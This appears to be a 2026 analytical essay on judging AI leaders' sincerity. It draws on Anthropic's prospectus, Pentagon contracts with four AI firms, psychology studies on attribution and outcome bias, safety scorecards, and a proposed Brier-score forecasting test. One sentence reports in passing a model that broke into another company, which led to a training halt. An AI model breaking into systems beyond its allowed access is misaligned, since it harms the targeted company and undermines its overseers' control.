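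Anthropic's prospectus is very good evidence about its finances but very poor evidence about its commitment to its stated purpose, because investors could sue the company for hiding a debt but hardly for failing to benefit humanity. A Los Angeles Times columnist counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in its 318 pages, alongside the warning "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Even on finances, an admirer and a critic could quote very different figures that are both accurate. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 by one measure and a loss of $80.7 billion under standard accounting rules, mostly because of a $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes.

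### More than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts

Contracts rank fairly high in the table, but outsiders seldom get a complete one. In September 2026 The Intercept described more than 400 pages it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover the prototype agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, and later amendments.

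The readable parts show closer cooperation than the companies had announced. All four agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and comment on its AI strategy, and the Pentagon could share operational briefings and plans with them in return. Their engineers and policy experts would join its staff in tabletop exercises (simulated crises). Google also agreed to run seminars on responsible AI and brief officials on how adversaries use the technology. One aim of all four agreements was to refine the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

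Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. She pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were still talking about firm red lines long after they had signed contracts to build autonomous systems for the military. The papers do show that the companies worked closely with the Pentagon. It is less clear that the companies contradicted themselves, because an autonomous system can be a supply drone, and Amodei never opposed partly autonomous weapons. The language was also the same for all four companies, so it can't be used to distinguish between their leaders.

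The government blacked out its descriptions of the work it added later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Only OpenAI's papers include an agreement for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. OpenAI's agreement has a section on oversight and the released Google and xAI papers have none, but the comparable documents are missing, so this doesn't show that Google and xAI accepted less oversight. Readers can't be sure every page comes from a final contract, since the Pentagon disowned the page about "minimal refusal rates" after releasing it.

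Reporters have to fill such gaps with guesses. The Pentagon announced classified-network deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use". In *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, The Decoder could only presume that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

Even a complete contract wouldn't show how the armed forces use a model. After an American airstrike killed about 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that Congress and the public often can't see whether military AI follows the laws of war. It also questions whether the Pentagon has enough data on privately owned systems to monitor them itself.

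### Four ways to misjudge a leader

Even people with good evidence tend to attribute actions to a person's character when the situation forced those actions. The psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris demonstrated this in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). They gave American students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and asked them to estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). They told some students that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that an instructor had assigned it.

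When the writer had chosen a side, the average estimates were 59.6 for the favourable essay and 17.4 for the hostile one. An assigned essay shows little about its author, so the two estimates should then have been close, but they were 44.1 and 22.9. Half of the original 42-point gap remained, although the students knew that the writers had no choice. A small gap may have been reasonable, because a fluent defence of Castro might hint at some sympathy for him, but not one this large.

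AI leaders have more freedom than those writers did. But Hassabis did not control whether Google signed its classified agreement, and almost any manager would have halted training after a model broke into another company. Someone who treats the agreement as proof that Hassabis is cynical, or the halt as proof that Altman is conscientious, makes the students' mistake. It helps to ask what a different person in the same job would have done. Circumstances don't excuse every leader, though, since most people in Musk's position could have published xAI's safety documents on time.

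Knowing how a decision turned out also distorts judgement of it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rated the same medical decision as better when the patient did well, even though they had all the information the doctor had. Amodei's decision to refuse the Pentagon's terms didn't change, but it looked reckless on the day of the designation, wise after the first court victory, damaging after the appeals court ruled and shrewd when the shares valued the company at $2 trillion.

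Memorable cases can give a false picture too, because reporters notice broken promises more than kept ones. Suppose a company keeps its word in 90 decisions out of 100. If the press covers half of the breaches but only one in twenty of the other decisions, the public will hear of five broken promises and four or five kept ones. A reader relying on that coverage would conclude that the company keeps its word about half the time. Google's quiet withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest became public, which is rare for such refusals. Reporting can also mislead in a company's favour, when its press office announces every sacrifice and nobody leaks the compromises.

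A reputation for safety that brings in business doesn't prove that a company's leaders are sincere or that they are insincere. Some cynics argue that Anthropic's caution must be marketing because it attracts customers, but people can profit from a belief they sincerely hold, just as a surgeon who earns more by being careful may still care about her patients. Admirers make the opposite mistake when they treat the reputation as proof of good character, since an opportunist selling to nervous companies would cultivate the same one.

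The Los Angeles Times columnist compared Anthropic's stated purpose with "Don't be evil", the motto associated with Google's founders when the company went public in 2004. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused Google of deceiving users about privacy. In a second case, about Apple's Safari browser, Google paid a $22.5 million penalty, a record at the time. It settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. The founders may well have believed the motto in 2004, but it was a poor guide to how Google would treat privacy.

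### Are the warnings of catastrophe sincere?

Several AI leaders have said their technology could kill everyone. Some critics think this is a sales technique, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Others suspect the leaders want rules that would burden smaller rivals, or want to distract people from the harm AI already does.

The usual reply is that if warnings about AI were good for business, the biggest technology companies would issue them too, but their leaders have mostly played down the danger. When Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he wasn't worried at all. This is decent evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy to exaggerate the danger, but weaker evidence about any one start-up.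 A start-up may need to seem world-changing to raise money and recruit, while a giant with many products has more to lose from frightened regulators.

Altman's statements have changed with his position. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to sell then, which is some evidence that he was sincere, but three months later he was proposing an AI project to Musk, who was wealthy and had the same fear. In November 2023, as head of a large company, he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction. He may have learned something from building the models, softened his language for investors and officials, or never been very worried, and his statements are consistent with all three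 explanations.

The Pentagon documents give sceptics a new argument because they show that all four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which makes warnings about future AI part of what they sell to the government. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far contain little evidence and favour risks that suit them, such as an arms race with other countries or speculative threats to humanity's existence. She also said companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. That is a good reason to pay for independent assessments, but not to assume the warnings are false, because scientists who don't run AI companies, including Yoshua Bengio, have given similar ones.

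Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, telling investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". This adds little evidence that the company is sincere, because investors can sue a company for omitting a danger but can hardly sue it for warning of one that never occurs.

Most of these leaders are probably sincere to some degree, since several of them said they feared AI before saying so could have helped them much. But a forecaster learns less from their sincerity than both sides of the dispute assume, because a person who thinks AI could kill everyone may refuse to build it or may decide to build it first and more carefully. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all chose to build it. A leader's stated plans for dealing with the danger are therefore more useful to a forecaster than how much he fears it.

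### Scorecards for companies

Two groups of researchers have tried to measure what companies do without guessing at anyone's motives. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration, mostly in 2023. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

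The other scorecard appears about twice a year. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. The experts saw evidence on 37 indicators, and each chose how much weight to give them. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. The table compares the results with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

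| Company | Safety index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 | White House indicators met, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 83.3% |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 66.7% |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | Did not sign |

The small differences in score mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, in an edition with two new indicators and a new reviewer. It led Anthropic on the White House promises by one question out of 30, but the two researchers had initially disagreed on about seven questions per company. The wide gap between xAI and the top three is harder to dismiss, though the reviewers had less information about xAI because it did not return its survey this time.

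Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence, though for most of the promises the companies had never agreed to publish any. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was about 17%, but a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because many of them didn't make any. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Disclosure can also change while conduct stays the same. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers became less open about their main models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before.

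A high total score can hide the failures that matter most for judging a leader. OpenAI scored highest on keeping the White House promises, but one of the five indicators it missed was giving its trust and safety teams enough power. This is consistent with Leike's complaint when he left the company.

A company's score reflects its staff, budget, products and legal duties as well as its leader's values. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of several Chinese companies largely to Chinese regulation. No frontier AI company has changed its leader since the index began, so nobody can check whether a new leader would change a company's score. The reviewers' values also affect the grades. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", while Amodei maintains that the military's use of Claude stayed within his red lines because a human made the final decision.

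The index also partly measures leaders' stated views, so it isn't an independent test of whether those views predict company conduct. One indicator covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Leaders who talk more about danger therefore raise their companies' scores. Yet despite his warnings, Musk runs the lowest-scoring company of the five, below Zuckerberg's.

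The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in the results, because it campaigns for stricter control of AI and says in its two-page summary that it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Its reviewers concluded that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match what the companies do, and that stated commitments are therefore "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". They may be right, but they did not compare forecasts made with and without those statements.

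Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the reviewers' judgement that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Because these companies have very different leaders, a shared pressure such as competition is a better explanation than four leaders separately changing their minds.

### A test with forecasts written in advance

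A fairer test would record predictions before the leader decides. Take Amodei's choice in February 2026. One forecaster reads only what he has said and signed, and gives an 80% chance that he will refuse the Pentagon's terms. Another sees only the money, the threats and the competition, and gives 30%. Once the answer is known, each forecast gets a penalty equal to the square of its error. If he refuses, the penalties are:

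values: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

incentives: (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49

If he accepts, the scores are 0.64 and 0.09, and the lower score is better. This rule, called the Brier score, also discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.22 if she says 80%.

Comparing the two forecasts would not be enough, because the one based on stated values could be less accurate than the one based on incentives and still add useful information. The test also needs a forecaster who sees both. If she is more accurate over many decisions than the forecaster who sees only incentives, the leader's statements helped. Another group could get the same facts about incentives but a different leader's statements, with the names removed. If Zuckerberg's statements help people predict Amodei's decisions as well as Amodei's own do, then Amodei's statements contain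 little information specific to him.

One decision wouldn't show which forecaster is better. Suppose leaders in such disputes refuse 70% of the time, and the forecaster using values always says 80% while the other always says 30%. The first forecaster's penalty would be lower by 0.15 on average, but results would vary so much that a researcher would need about 37 independent decisions before that advantage was twice its standard error. Six leaders don't face that many dramatic choices in a year, so the list would have to include routine ones, chosen before anyone knew which would become news. Examples include whether Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report on time, whether Meta releases the weights of its next main model, and whether xAI answers the next safety survey. Outsiders can check all of these, but not the start of a training run or a clause in a classified contract.

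The main accounts of the Pentagon dispute don't appear to include any probability of a refusal that a prediction market or named forecaster gave before Amodei announced his decision on 26 February. The view that his stated values pointed to a refusal therefore comes from people who already knew he had refused, so it deserves somewhat less weight. A market price from that week would help, but traders would have considered both his values and his incentives, so the price level alone couldn't separate the two. A jump in the price just after he published an essay, with no other news, would separate them better.

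Turner's correct prediction about Google is closer to a fair test, because he wrote it down before the company signed. But neither he nor the managers who expected the opposite gave a probability, so nobody can score their predictions.
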